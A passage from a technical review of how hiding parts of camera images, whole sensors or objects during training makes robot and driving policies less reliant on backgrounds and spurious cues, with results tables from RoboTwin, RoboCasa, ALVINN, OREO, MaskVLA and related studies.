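The main tests used RoboTwin, a simulator for two-armed robots. The policies learned 50 tasks from 50 demonstrations each, always with the same background. Each policy then attempted every task 30 times with new table and wall textures. The standard policy succeeded in 7.6% of attempts, and Random Erasing raised this to 27.4%.

The best covers came from a method called Structured Diverse Occlusion. Half are cut-outs of natural objects and half are geometric or computer-generated patterns, all adapted from the occluders that Coggan and Tong made for object recognition. None show robots handling objects. Robots trained with these covers in one camera view at a time had a 53.4% success rate on unseen backgrounds, compared with 58.1% when the covers appeared in all three views.

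The group then tested the standard policy and the policy trained with covers in all views under other changes, including 1,500 trials on a physical robot. These consisted of 30 attempts at each of five tasks, for both policies and five conditions:

| Test condition | Simulation, standard | Simulation, occlusion | Physical robot, standard | Physical robot, occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 74.9% | 80.2% | 80.7% | 86.0% |
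| New background | 7.6% | 58.1% | 0.7% (blue), 1.3% (brown) | 78.0% (blue), 65.3% (brown) |
| New lighting | 65.9% | 77.5% | 10.0% | 72.7% |
| Extra objects | 18.6% | 62.5% | 49.3% | 56.0% |

Occlusion training raised success by 5.3 points even in the familiar scene, both in simulation and on the physical robot, so some of the improvement in the other rows is a general gain in skill. Comparing how much each policy lost relative to its own success in the familiar scene helps isolate the protection against a shift.

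By this measure, the simulated lighting change was mild. The standard policy lost 9.0 points and the occlusion-trained policy lost 2.7. Dimming the real lights lowered their scores by 70.7 and 13.3 points, respectively. The large benefit of occlusion training here is surprising, because covering part of an image doesn't hide its overall brightness. One possible reason is that dim light also changes how the tabletop looks, so a policy that relies less on the tabletop loses less. The experiment did not separate this effect from other effects of dim light.

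Training on partly covered images made the policy much less sensitive to extra objects in simulation but barely helped on the physical robot. In simulation, extra objects lowered the standard policy's score by 56.3 points and the occlusion-trained policy's by 17.7. On the physical robot, the drops were 31.4 and 30.0 points.

On the physical robot, the effect of extra objects depended on the task. They reduced the standard policy's success at placing a red block on a plate from 90.0% to 3.3%, and the occlusion-trained policy's from 96.7% to 26.7%. Both policies still lifted a black bag in 90.0% of attempts. In a task that required picking up several things in sequence, the occlusion-trained policy succeeded in 17 of 30 attempts, slightly fewer than the standard policy's 20. The robot may respond to an extra object as well as the target, and training on partly covered images does not teach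 a policy which of the two to pick up.

The gains on new backgrounds were also uneven, although all 50 simulated tasks improved. Successes at stacking two blocks rose from 0 to 19 in 30 attempts. Successes at arranging blocks by size rose only from 0 to 2, but even in the familiar scene, the occlusion-trained policy succeeded at that task only half the time.

All these policies belong to one family of models, but the benefit within that family did not depend on one training objective. Ding and colleagues repeated the background test with a model that generates video and movements together, and with one that computes the movements needed to produce a predicted change in the scene. Structured covers in one view raised the first model's success rate from 11.0% to 65.0% and the second's from 16.4% to 63.8%.

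### The shape, colour and strength of the covers

The covers differed greatly in how well they worked. The table includes a second simulator, RoboCasa, in which the training backgrounds already varied:

| Covers used in training | RoboTwin, unseen backgrounds | RoboCasa, varied backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.6% | 53.9% |
| One rectangle in a single colour (Random Erasing) | 27.4% | 58.9% |
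| Square patches, each in its own colour | 22.2% | 61.1% |
| Square patches, all in one colour | 30.1% | 66.7% |
| Scattered pixels, each in its own colour | 29.5% | 63.3% |
| Scattered pixels, all in one colour | 34.8% | 68.9% |
| Mixture of rectangles and one-colour patches and pixels | 36.9% | 62.2% |
| Structured covers, natural textures replaced by one colour | 50.6% | 70.6% |
| Structured covers with natural textures | 53.4% | 68.3% |
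| Structured covers, weaker but in all views | 41.2% | 66.7% |
| Structured covers, full strength in all views | 58.1% | 73.3% |

(Unless stated otherwise, the covers appeared in one view at a time.)

The shape of the covers mattered most on RoboTwin, where structured covers without natural textures did 15.8 points better than scattered pixels in one colour and won on 42 of the 50 tasks. Mixing three simple kinds of cover added little, so variety alone does not explain the advantage. Structured covers also differ from the simple ones in their size, their position and how connected their parts are. The experiments did not vary these properties separately, so a developer designing new covers cannot tell which to copy.

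Replacing the natural textures with a plain colour made little difference. It lowered success by 2.8 points on RoboTwin and raised it by 2.2 on RoboCasa, both within the variation between tasks. Coggan and Tong had found that natural textures made networks' errors on covered objects more like people's, but that benefit applies when objects in the test images are covered, and the robot's test images had no artificial covers. When the covers were patches or pixels, using one colour for the whole image worked better than giving each its own colour.

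The third comparison varied how strongly each view was covered. One version covered a share ρ of a single view, and another covered ρ/3 of each of the three views, so the nominal total was the same. Concentrating the covers in one view gave a 53.4% success rate on RoboTwin, compared with 41.2% for spreading them out. Spread-out covers hide at most a third of any image, so most of the tabletop stays visible in every view, whereas concentrated covers can hide almost all of one view. Covering a share ρ of all three views raised success by another 4.7 points but required three times as much covering. *MaskVLA* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) takes concentration to its limit by sometimes blanking the main camera completely.

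### Smaller gains when training backgrounds vary

On RoboCasa, the policies learned 18 household tasks from 9,126 demonstrations with randomized backgrounds. Full-strength structured covers raised success from 53.9% to 73.3%. The 19.4-point gain was smaller than the 50.5-point gain on RoboTwin, partly because the standard policy had less room to improve on RoboCasa. The covers reduced failures by 42% on RoboCasa and 55% on RoboTwin.

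The two gains also measure different things, because RoboCasa's test backgrounds were randomized like its training backgrounds, with no strict separation between familiar and unseen ones. Some of the 19.4-point gain may therefore come from a general improvement in skill, like the 5.3-point gain in RoboTwin's familiar scene.

The choice of cover mattered less on RoboCasa. Scattered pixels in one colour gave 15.0 points of the 19.4-point gain, and structured covers without natural textures did only 1.7 points better. With ten attempts per task, the 95% interval for that difference is −6.1 to 10.0 points. Developers whose demonstrations already include many backgrounds can expect some benefit from covers, but have little evidence for preferring elaborate ones.

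### Measuring how far the background changes the movements

To measure reliance on the background directly, Ding and colleagues used the simulated scenes with redrawn tables and walls mentioned earlier. The measure is

D = E[d(a(O′; ε), a(O; ε))],

where O is the original set of camera images, O′ is the same scene with new textures, and a is the predicted sequence of movements. The model generates movements from random noise ε, which stays the same for both predictions so that any difference comes from the textures. The distance d is a normalized root-mean-square difference, and E is the average over scenes and textures. The group used 100 scenes from ten tasks, five textures and the first 24 steps of each prediction.

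D was 0.247 for the standard policy, 0.138 with Random Erasing, 0.080 with structured covers in one view, and 0.056 with structured covers in all views. Across the 13 training methods, D correlated with success on unseen backgrounds at −0.97. A straight line fitted to 12 of the methods predicted the success rate of the thirteenth with an average error of 3.8 points.

D therefore measures use in the sense defined earlier. A low D does not by itself show that a policy is good, because a policy that ignored its cameras completely would score zero. Comparing D across these 13 policies is informative because they all succeeded in 75% to 83% of attempts in the familiar scene. Their ranking in that scene did not predict robustness well. Training with scattered pixels in one colour gave the highest success rate there, 82.7%, but only 34.8% on unseen backgrounds.

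The correlation supports the view that the standard policy failed because its movements depended on the background. It does not show how covering parts of the images reduced that dependence, since any method that made the policy ignore textures would both lower D and raise success.

### Missing evidence or new appearances

A coloured cover hides part of a training image, so the policy has to choose its movements from what remains visible. The cover also adds a colour and a shape that no demonstration contained. A large red shape across the table, for example, looks somewhat like a new tabletop, and the policy must still make the same movements. The gain could therefore come from practice with new appearances rather than practice with missing information.

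A comparison using Fast-WAM separates the effect of hiding information from the effect of adding new colours. The model converts images into tokens, lists of numbers that each describe a patch of about 32×32 pixels. In latent masking, it receives ordinary images but cannot use a random selection of their tokens, which removes information without adding colour. The matched pixel version paints random patches of the same size in one random colour. Both versions leave half of the examples whole and hide up to a third of the combined image in the rest.

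Success on unseen backgrounds rose from 7.6% to 17.0% with latent masking and to 20.6% with painted patches. At face value, missing information alone produced 9.4 of the 13.0 points gained with painted patches, or 72%. The 3.6-point difference between the two methods is less certain than its 95% interval of 1.5 to 5.7 points suggests, because Ding and colleagues trained each policy only once and the interval covers variation between tasks but not between training runs. On the ten tasks used to measure sensitivity, latent masking scored higher, with 25.0% against 24.0% for painted patches.

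Latent masking may also remove less information than it appears to. The encoder processes the whole image before any tokens are hidden, so the remaining tokens may still contain some information about neighbouring hidden ones. If so, the comparison would underestimate how much hiding information helps.

In RoboCasa, by contrast, latent masking lowered success from 53.9% to 51.1%, while painted patches raised it to 59.4%. Removing information alone therefore brought no measured benefit when the backgrounds already varied. The interval for the difference between the two methods is wide, from −1.7 to 18.9 percentage points.

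These two masks were also far less effective than the structured covers. They hid an average of a twelfth of the combined image, nominally the same amount as structured covers in one view, which reached 53.4%. The total amount hidden therefore cannot explain the difference. Ding and colleagues did not apply structured shapes to the tokens, so the latent-masking result explains little of the main gain.

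The results of the colour experiments also fit both explanations. If only new appearances mattered, we might expect more colours and natural textures to help more, and they did not. But one colour spread over a large connected area looks more like a new surface than many small specks do, so new appearances could still explain the result.

Covering one camera view at a time gave most of the benefit of covering all three. This gives some support to the role of new appearances, because the other two cameras can still show the tabletop and the policy rarely has to work without it. In the earlier calculations, a feature with several carriers kept nearly all of its influence unless training removed the carriers together. The evidence is only indirect, though, because the cameras may show different parts of the table.

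A better test would train three policies on images covered by the same structured shapes, with the shapes filled with random colours for the first policy, filled with a single fixed colour for the second, and used to block tokens for the third. If the policy trained with random colours performed much better than the others, that would show that new appearances matter. If all three performed similarly, the benefit would more likely come from missing information.

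### Simple noise compared with realistic scenes

In *Augmentron*, Tandon, Doriwala and colleagues (2026) compared realistic backgrounds with crude ones on a physical robot that put a cup on a saucer, folded a towel and placed a flower in a vase. Realistic backgrounds might work better if practice with new appearances is important. The team fine-tuned a policy that had broad pretraining on robot data, using 1,793 demonstrations with or without altered copies.

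One set of copies applied simple corruptions to everything except the robot and the objects needed for the task. Another, made with a system called RoboEngine, had new backgrounds generated separately for each frame. Augmentron, the group's own method, generates a scene once and then draws it from the position of each camera, so the background stays consistent over time and between views. Each figure combines 150 trials:

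| Altered copies added | Familiar scene | Extra objects | Steel work surface |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 18.0% | 50.7% |
| Simple corruptions | 68.7% | 52.0% | 48.0% |
| Backgrounds generated for each frame | 57.3% | 53.3% | 41.3% |
| Consistent generated scenes | 71.3% | 66.0% | 60.7% |

Generated backgrounds did no better overall than simple corruptions, which agrees with the small effect of natural textures in Ding and colleagues' experiments. The policy trained with consistent scenes did better, but it had 50% more training data than the other two policies trained with altered copies. The policy in the first row had a shorter training run, so its figures are only a rough baseline.

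A fairer comparison replaced half of the recorded demonstrations with Augmentron's versions and kept the amount of data and the length of training the same. The success rate rose from 18.0% to 45.3% with extra objects and from 50.7% to 67.3% on the steel surface. Varying the scene can therefore help even when it leaves fewer original images.

Ding's group found a different pattern on its physical robot, where covering parts of the camera images helped greatly with new surfaces but little with extra objects. The policy that Tandon and colleagues fine-tuned lost only 16 points on the steel surface, perhaps because its pretraining included many surfaces. How much a method helps therefore depends on what the starting policy can already handle.

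### Covers placed along crop rows

Farm robots face a different problem, because real leaves and debris block their cameras. In *CA-Cut*, Mamo and Choi (2025) trained a network to guide a robot between rows of corn. The network marks three points in each image: the point where the rows seem to meet in the distance, and the points where the left and right rows leave the picture. A controller can use these points to work out the robot's heading and its position between the rows.

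Their method, Crop-Aligned Cutout, puts ten black squares on each training image and places some of them near the rows. The centre of such a square is

c = v + α(p − v) + z,

where v is the distant meeting point, p is the point where one of the two rows leaves the picture, α is a random number between 0 and 1, and z is random noise. Without the noise, every square would be centred exactly on a row. The remaining squares can fall anywhere. Each square is 60 pixels wide in an image of 320×240, so it hides just under 5% of the picture.

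At the original resolution of 1280×720, the average error was 31.4 pixels after training with ordinary image changes such as blur and colour variation. It was 25.0 with ten squares placed at random, 22.6 with all ten near the rows, and 19.8 with five near the rows and five at random. The squares near the rows were positioned with random noise that had a standard deviation of 100 pixels, so many landed well away from a row. Reducing the standard deviation to 50 raised the error from 19.8 to 24.2. Covering therefore worked best when it hid parts of the rows and much of their surroundings.

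This result differs from those of the malware and CIFAR-100 experiments, in which covering important regions lowered accuracy, because a crop row is highly redundant. If a square hides some of the plants, the others still show where the row runs.

Mamo and Choi used 1,030 labelled images from five recordings, training on the first 80% of each recording and testing on the rest. They averaged five training runs, but used the test images to choose when to stop each run, which probably makes all the reported errors slightly too small. They tested only the network's predictions and did not use them to drive a robot. The study is good evidence that covering parts of the training images helps when plants block the view, but they did not isolate the effect of new lighting or an unfamiliar field.

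### Varying the light and the scene directly

Robotics researchers combined simulated obstructions and lighting in training images well before world-action models. In *Visual Servoing from Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Bateux, Marchand and colleagues studied visual servoing, in which a robot moves its camera until the view matches a target image. They used one photograph of a flat scene to generate 11,000 views from different camera positions. To imitate lamps, they added bright and dark areas, and to imitate obstructions, they pasted in patches from unrelated photographs. They then trained an AlexNet on these images to estimate the camera's position relative to the original view.

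In a test on a real robot, Bateux and colleagues changed the light from three lamps while the camera was moving and put objects, and briefly a hand, in front of the scene. The position error reached 10 cm during the worst disturbances but fell below 1 mm once they ended. They did not test a network trained without the artificial lights and patches, so the experiment doesn't show how much either addition helped.

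Later experiments varied one factor at a time. Wang (2025), in *A Study on Enhancing the Generalization Ability of Visuomotor Policies*, trained simulated robots on six tasks with random changes in only the lighting, the tabletop texture or another part of the set-up. Average success was as follows:

| What varied in training | Tested with varied lighting | Tested with varied tabletops |
|---|---|---|
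| Neither lighting, tabletop nor camera | 56% | 12% |
| Lighting | 76% | 16% |
| Tabletop texture | 45% | 75% |
| Camera position | 28% | 8% |

Varying a factor in training helped greatly with that factor but little with the other. Training with varied tabletops lowered success under varied lighting by 11 points, and training with varied camera positions halved it. Wang concludes that the kinds of variation reinforce one another, but these figures give that claim little support. In a separate test, a policy trained in simulation with several factors varied together grasped a real cube in 44% of attempts, compared with 28% for one trained without variation.

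Structured covers, by contrast, improved success with a new tabletop and with new lighting, though they imitated neither. This may be their main practical advantage over direct variation when a developer cannot predict how conditions will change. The comparison is indirect because the two studies used different policies and tests. The methods can also be combined. In the RoboCasa results, covers added 19.4 points to a policy that had already trained on varied backgrounds.

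Varying the backgrounds in training demonstrations can also make learning harder when there are few demonstrations. In *Attention from Action, for Action*, Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that with 100 demonstrations per task, complex backgrounds could obscure the features needed for the task and outweigh the benefit of variety. With 1,000 demonstrations, varied backgrounds consistently helped.

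Seeker learns which part of the image best predicts the robot's next movement. It crops the main camera's view to that region and, during training, blends other textures mainly into the rest of the image. On three physical tasks, success under new lighting or backgrounds averaged 60.0%, compared with 20.0% for the best alternative. In the familiar scene, success averaged 76.7%, compared with 48.3%. Seeker did better under new lighting (72%) than on new backgrounds (48%). It also crops the images at test time, which removes much of the background that the policy could otherwise rely on.

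A policy can also learn explicitly that two different images show the same situation. Yang, Finn and Sadigh (2025), in *Invariance Co-training for Robot Visual Generalization*, used still images of the same scene with different lighting, camera positions and surrounding objects. Their network turns each image into a vector f. For two images u and v of the same situation, it minimizes

‖f(u) − f(v)‖²,

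which pulls the vectors together. For an image w of a different situation, it minimizes

max(0, ½ − ‖f(u) − f(w)‖²),

which pushes the vectors apart until their squared distance reaches ½. Without the second term, the network could give every image the same vector and lose the information it needs to act.

Training with this loss encourages much the same stability that D measures. The paper reports success rates about 40% higher than ordinary imitation learning on real robots, and 18% higher than policies trained with images from generative models. The still images are easier to collect than demonstrations because they need no recorded movements, but the method needs many of them. Increasing the number of simulated scenes from 100 to 10,000 raised the success rate with new camera positions from 27% to 43%.

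### Predicting objects instead of appearances

Training world-action models to predict future video also encourages them to represent the background, because the video includes it. *Mask World Model* (Lou, Chi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by training the model to predict future maps instead, which show the robot and the relevant objects as plain coloured regions without lighting or surface texture. The model needs the maps only in training and works from ordinary camera images afterwards.

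They compared it on four physical tasks with GE-ACT, which predicts ordinary video, and with π0, a general robot policy:

| Test condition | GE-ACT | π0 | Mask World Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 23.8% | 38.8% | 67.5% |
| New background | 3.8% | 13.8% | 27.5% |
| New lighting | 18.8% | 17.5% | 56.3% |
| New object colours | 15.0% | 26.3% | 42.5% |

Much of this advantage was already present in the familiar scene. Averaged over the three changes, Mask World Model kept 62% of its original success, compared with 53% for GE-ACT and 49% for π0. It kept more under new lighting, but its success still fell by more than half on new backgrounds. Removing appearance from the prediction target therefore does not stop a policy from relying on the background, because the background is still in its camera images. Ding's group instead covered part of the input images and kept the full video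 as the target, and its policy improved greatly on new backgrounds. Nobody has yet compared the two methods in the same model.

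## Driving and robot policies trained with whole inputs or objects removed

A policy trained on demonstrations learns to predict an expert's actions. It can lower its loss by using any cue that predicts an action, even one that didn't cause it. For example, a driver brakes because of a stop sign, but the car's falling speed also predicts that the driver will keep braking. Covering parts of the camera image can't hide such a cue if it reaches the policy through another input. Researchers have therefore tried removing a whole sensor, the record of past motion, or every part of the image that shows a particular object.

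A cue that predicts the expert's actions well can be useless once the policy acts alone. Suppose an expert driver brakes for four seconds at every stop sign, and the policy chooses an action five times a second. A policy that repeats the previous action is right in 19 of the 20 braking steps and wrong only in the first. When the policy drives the car, the previous action is its own rather than the expert's, so it never starts to brake.

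### ALVINN and the patch of grass

ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network) steered a converted van at Carnegie Mellon University in the early 1990s. The network received a 30×32-pixel camera image, passed it through four hidden units, and chose among 30 steering directions. It learned a new type of road from about four minutes of human driving.

Pomerleau (1992), in *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance*, describes a driving network that relied on the grass along the left side of a highway. The further left the van was, the larger the patch of grass in the upper left corner of the image, so the size of the patch predicted how far to steer right. The network gave that corner large weights and made little use of the centre and bottom of the image. When a guardrail replaced the grass, the average steering error more than doubled.

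Pomerleau reports other shortcuts in *Neural Network Vision for Robot Driving*. One network learned to follow a dirt road by the ditch on its right. When the van drove in the opposite direction, the ditch was on the left, and the van swerved from side to side. Another shortcut came from the training method. To teach the network to recover from mistakes, Pomerleau shifted and rotated the camera images and filled in the missing pixels. The first filling method left smears whose length revealed the correct steering direction, and the network relied on these smears, which real camera images do not contain. A more realistic method reduced the average steering error from 3.5 to 2.2 output units.

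Pomerleau argued that longer training would not necessarily stop the network from relying on the grass. If the grass is a good guide for many miles and misleading only on an occasional bridge, using it still lowers the total error. He first tried adding independent random noise to every pixel, but this made steering worse at every noise level. The noise hid the thin lane markings but left the large patch of grass recognizable.

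His solution, structured noise, changed whole objects in the training images:

1. Leave the image unchanged in one of every four presentations.
2. In the others, choose a random starting pixel, usually near one of the upper corners.
3. Find the connected region of similar brightness around that pixel. If it is about the size of a real object, give the whole region a new random brightness.
4. If it is not, draw a new object there in one random brightness.

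The shape of a new object depends on a randomly chosen hidden unit h. Starting from pixel s, the object includes pixel i if

α|w_ih − w_sh| + (1 − α)‖i − s‖ < T,

where w_ih is the weight from pixel i to unit h, ‖i − s‖ is the distance between the pixels, α balances the two terms, and T limits the object's size. The first term makes the object follow a pattern to which the hidden unit responds, so it disturbs the network strongly for its size. The second keeps the object compact. Structured noise thus used the network's own weights to decide what to change, three decades before Saliency Guided Dropout.

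In *Progress in Neural Network-based Vision for Autonomous Robot Driving* (1992), Pomerleau reported that a network trained without structured noise on a two-mile stretch of highway drove about four miles before a barrier on a bridge made it swerve sharply. A network trained with structured noise drove 21.2 miles on the same highway in its best run, which ended when the road's width changed. The van drove at up to 55 miles per hour.

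Comparing two drives is weak evidence, but the steering errors on recorded images support the same conclusion. The network trained with structured noise steered about as accurately on images with a guardrail as on the whole test set. Its weights from the upper corners were also small, and it relied mainly on the line along the left of the lane. Pomerleau recognized that the method depends on redundancy, because the lane markings must stay visible when the grass changes. Placing most of the noise near the upper corners helped keep them visible.

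### Hiding the car's past motion

In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) trained a driving policy at the self-driving company Waymo on about 26 million examples, equal to 60 days of driving. The network receives drawings of the scene from above rather than camera images. The drawings show the road, stop signs, traffic lights, other vehicles, the planned route and a trail of points marking the car's own positions over the past eight seconds. The network uses them to predict the car's path for the next two seconds.

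The trail creates the shortcut described above, because the network may learn to stop at a sign only if the car is already slowing down. Bansal and colleagues therefore erased the trail in half of the training examples and kept only the car's current position. In those examples, the network had to predict a stop from something else in the drawing, such as the stop sign.

All five models in their experiments used this method, so the results do not show how much it helped. In 20 simulated scenes, the final model behaved correctly both with the stop sign and after the researchers removed it, which shows that it used the right feature.

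Hiding past motion was not enough to produce a good driver. The simplest model, which only imitated the expert, handled stop signs and red lights. But it failed all 20 tests that started with the car out of position on a curve, and it hit a parked car about half the time. The final model was also trained on artificially disturbed paths, with penalties for collisions and for leaving the road. It recovered in every curve test and hit the parked car in 10% of attempts. The simplest model still predicted the expert's recorded paths more accurately, so accuracy on recordings did not reliably show how well a model would drive.

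### Removing every unit that shows the same object

Evidence of past actions can also appear in the image itself. *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2021) gives an example from the video game Pong. A policy trained with the score on the screen played poorly when tested, whether or not the score was visible. A policy trained with the score masked could play with the score masked or visible.

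The paper's method, OREO, hides objects without needing labels for them:

1. Train a separate network to compress the demonstration images. It divides each image into a grid and describes each position by the closest of 512 learned codes. Positions that show similar things, such as the two paddles in Pong, tend to receive the same or similar codes.
2. For each training image, drop each code with probability 0.5.
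3. In the policy's feature map, set every position with a dropped code to zero and double the remaining values.
4. Train the policy to predict the expert's action from what is left.

All positions with the same code disappear together, so an object with a single code cannot remain partly visible. Nothing is hidden at test time.

The main test used 27 Atari games with the previous action printed on the screen as a number. The scores in the table are normalized so that random play gets 0% and a human player 100%. The last two columns give success rates in a driving simulator, for policies trained on 150 demonstrations:

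| Method | Atari, mean | Atari, median | Driving, one turn | Driving, longer routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary imitation | 73.2% | 44.1% | 43.0% | 16.9% |
| Dropout | 79.0% | 47.4% | 59.0% | 30.4% |
| DropBlock | 91.7% | 49.8% | 53.0% | 21.7% |
| Cutout | 69.5% | 42.0% | – | – |
| OREO | 105.6% | 51.2% | 70.0% | 35.7% |

OREO improved on ordinary imitation in 25 of the 27 games. Its advantage over DropBlock was 13.9 points in the mean but only 1.4 in the median, so a few games account for much of the mean difference. The driving results show less clearly that removing whole objects helps. Ordinary dropout gave more than half of OREO's gain, and on the longer routes the two methods differed by less than the variation between training runs. With so few demonstrations, part of the gain may come from less overfitting in general.

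OREO drops useful objects as often as misleading ones because it can't distinguish them. It also needs enough images to learn its codes. With only five demonstrations per game, it lost its advantage over dropout and DropBlock.

### Removing whole sensors

A vehicle with several sensors can come to depend on one of them, even when the others also show where the road goes. Liu, Siravuru and colleagues (2017) studied this in *Learning End-to-end Multimodal Sensor Policies for Autonomous Navigation*, using a racing simulator without other cars. Their policies learned by trial and error instead of from demonstrations, and took input from a camera, a laser scanner and physical measurements such as speed and position.

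Their method, Sensor Dropout, chooses which sensors to leave on at each training step. Three sensors allow seven combinations with at least one switched on, and training draws all seven equally often. Each sensor is therefore available in four-sevenths of the steps and has to work alone in one-seventh. The remaining signals are then multiplied by

(number of values from all sensors) / (number of values from the sensors left on),

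which keeps the total input to the next layer at a similar level. The camera supplied 87.9% of the values, so switching it off multiplied the others by about eight.

The policy trained with Sensor Dropout could still drive with neither the camera nor the laser, while policies trained with ordinary dropout or no dropout performed far worse when they lost just the camera. Liu and colleagues also compared the policy's sensitivity to the camera with its sensitivity to the other two sensors. With one learning algorithm, Sensor Dropout reduced this ratio on the test track from 1.72 to 1.09, where 1 means equal sensitivity. The policy relied on its sensors more evenly, although its final score in training was slightly lower.

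Adding noise to the sensors lowered the score by 9.8% with Sensor Dropout and by 51.7% in a comparison system, which used three single-sensor policies and a network that chose between them. The difference may therefore come from combining the sensors as well as from dropping them.

### Which camera to hide

Many recent robot policies are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Two-armed robots often have one main camera that sees the whole workspace and another on each wrist. Jiang and colleagues found that a vision-language-action model with this camera setup relied too heavily on the main camera. In MaskVLA, they blacked out the main camera's image in a small share of training steps so that the model would learn to use the wrist cameras as well.

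They trained the model on 50 demonstrations of each task in a plain simulated scene. They then tested it in similar scenes and in scenes with random lighting, textures and layouts:

| Task | Plain scene, ordinary | Plain scene, MaskVLA | Varied scenes, ordinary | Varied scenes, MaskVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjust a bottle | 96% | 98% | 96% | 96% |
| Open a laptop | 70% | 84% | 68% | 80% |
| Put an object in a cabinet | 50% | 76% | 50% | 58% |
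| Stack three bowls | 68% | 80% | 6% | 66% |
| Average | 71.0% | 84.5% | 55.0% | 75.0% |

In the varied scenes, average success across the four tasks rose by 20 percentage points. Stacking bowls accounted for 15 of those points, because success at that task rose by 60. Average success on the other three tasks rose from 71.3% to 78.0%.

Those three tasks give no sign that masking made the policy more robust to new scenes. The ordinary model's success rate fell by an average of 0.7 points from the plain scene to the varied ones, while MaskVLA's fell by 8.0. MaskVLA still succeeded more often, but because it was better at the tasks in general. Masking prevented a large drop only in the bowls task.

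The result also depends on how often the camera is blanked. Blanking it in 5% of steps gave an average of 69.5% in the varied scenes, 10% gave 74.0%, and 20% gave 50.0%, which is below ordinary training. The 75.0% in the table matches the average from using the best blanking rate for each task, so 74.0% is a fairer estimate of what a developer could get with a single rate.

Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Bimanual Vision-Language-Action Models via Embarrassingly Simple Modality Masking*, made the opposite choice and never hid the main camera. Their method hides three other kinds of input at random:

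- Both wrist views, always together. The two views often overlap, so hiding one could leave the same cue visible in the other.
- The whole written instruction.
- Some of the action queries, which are learned vectors that the model uses to collect the information for its movements. At least one always remains.

The model's attention mechanism, which passes information between inputs, gives hidden inputs a weight of zero. The remaining queries are scaled up, as in dropout, and nothing is hidden at test time.

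On ten simulated tasks, masking raised average success in the plain training scene from 41.0% to 62.7%, with gains on every task. In scenes with new backgrounds, lighting and extra objects, it raised success from 3.7% to about 15%, so the masked model still failed in most attempts. The masked model kept 24% of its training-scene success, compared with 9% for the ordinary model. Gains on a physical robot were larger, at 25.0 points in familiar scenes and 48.6 points with unfamiliar objects near the targets.

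When Cheng and colleagues hid the main view instead of the wrist views, success was 37.0% rather than 64.0%. They explain that the wrist cameras often cannot see where the object has to go. Jiang and colleagues got a seemingly contradictory result in the same simulator, but they chose tasks that need both the main and the wrist cameras, hid the main view rarely, and also found that hiding it too often did harm. The two groups also used different models, so their results do not establish which camera a developer should hide in general.

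### When the remaining inputs are not enough

Hiding one input can teach a policy to use a second input only if the second also contains the information the policy needs, as x₂ did in the two-feature example.

Suppose instead that a robot has to reach for a cup that only its main camera can see. The cup stands 10 cm to the left in half of the demonstrations and 10 cm to the right in the other half. When training hides that camera's image, the remaining inputs don't show which way to reach. With squared error, the policy's best output is then the average of the two movements, which takes the arm to the middle, where there is no cup.

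If the image is hidden by replacing it with black, the policy can learn to make this guess only when the image is black. Training on those steps then teaches it nothing useful about the cup, but doesn't necessarily worsen its movements when the camera works. In practice, it may still worsen them by changing weights that the policy also uses for ordinary images.

Replacing the image with one from another random demonstration is worse, because the policy cannot tell which images are wrong. If this happens in a share q of the steps, the best response to every image is

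(1 − q) × the movement that the image calls for.

With q = 0.2, the arm moves 8 cm instead of 10, even when the image is correct.

Hiding one sensor's input during training can be useful if a second sensor keeps working in conditions where the first one fails. In *E-VLA*, Zhai, Shi and colleagues (2026) added an event camera to a robot's wrist. An event camera records changes in brightness at each pixel instead of taking complete pictures, and it works in much dimmer light than an ordinary camera. They randomly dropped the ordinary images during training so that the policy wouldn't rely only on them.

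They tested the robot on picking up an object and placing it in a cup. The training data included scenes lit at 40 to 200 lux, a measure of illumination:

| Policy | 75 lux | 40 lux | 30 lux | 20 lux |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images only | 100% | 80% | 35% | 0% |
| Images and events | 100% | 100% | 90% | 90% |

When both policies were trained only on demonstrations at 200 lux, the policy with events succeeded in 45% of attempts at 20 lux, compared with 0% for the policy with images alone. These comparisons measure the combined benefit of the new sensor and the training method, so they do not show how much dropping the images contributed.

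The event camera did not help when it lacked the necessary information. When sorting objects by colour in dim light, the robot still grasped them reliably but often put them in the wrong cup, because the events gave little information about colour. When the robot stacked cubes, the cube in its gripper often blocked the target from view in both the ordinary images and the events, because both came from the same wrist camera.
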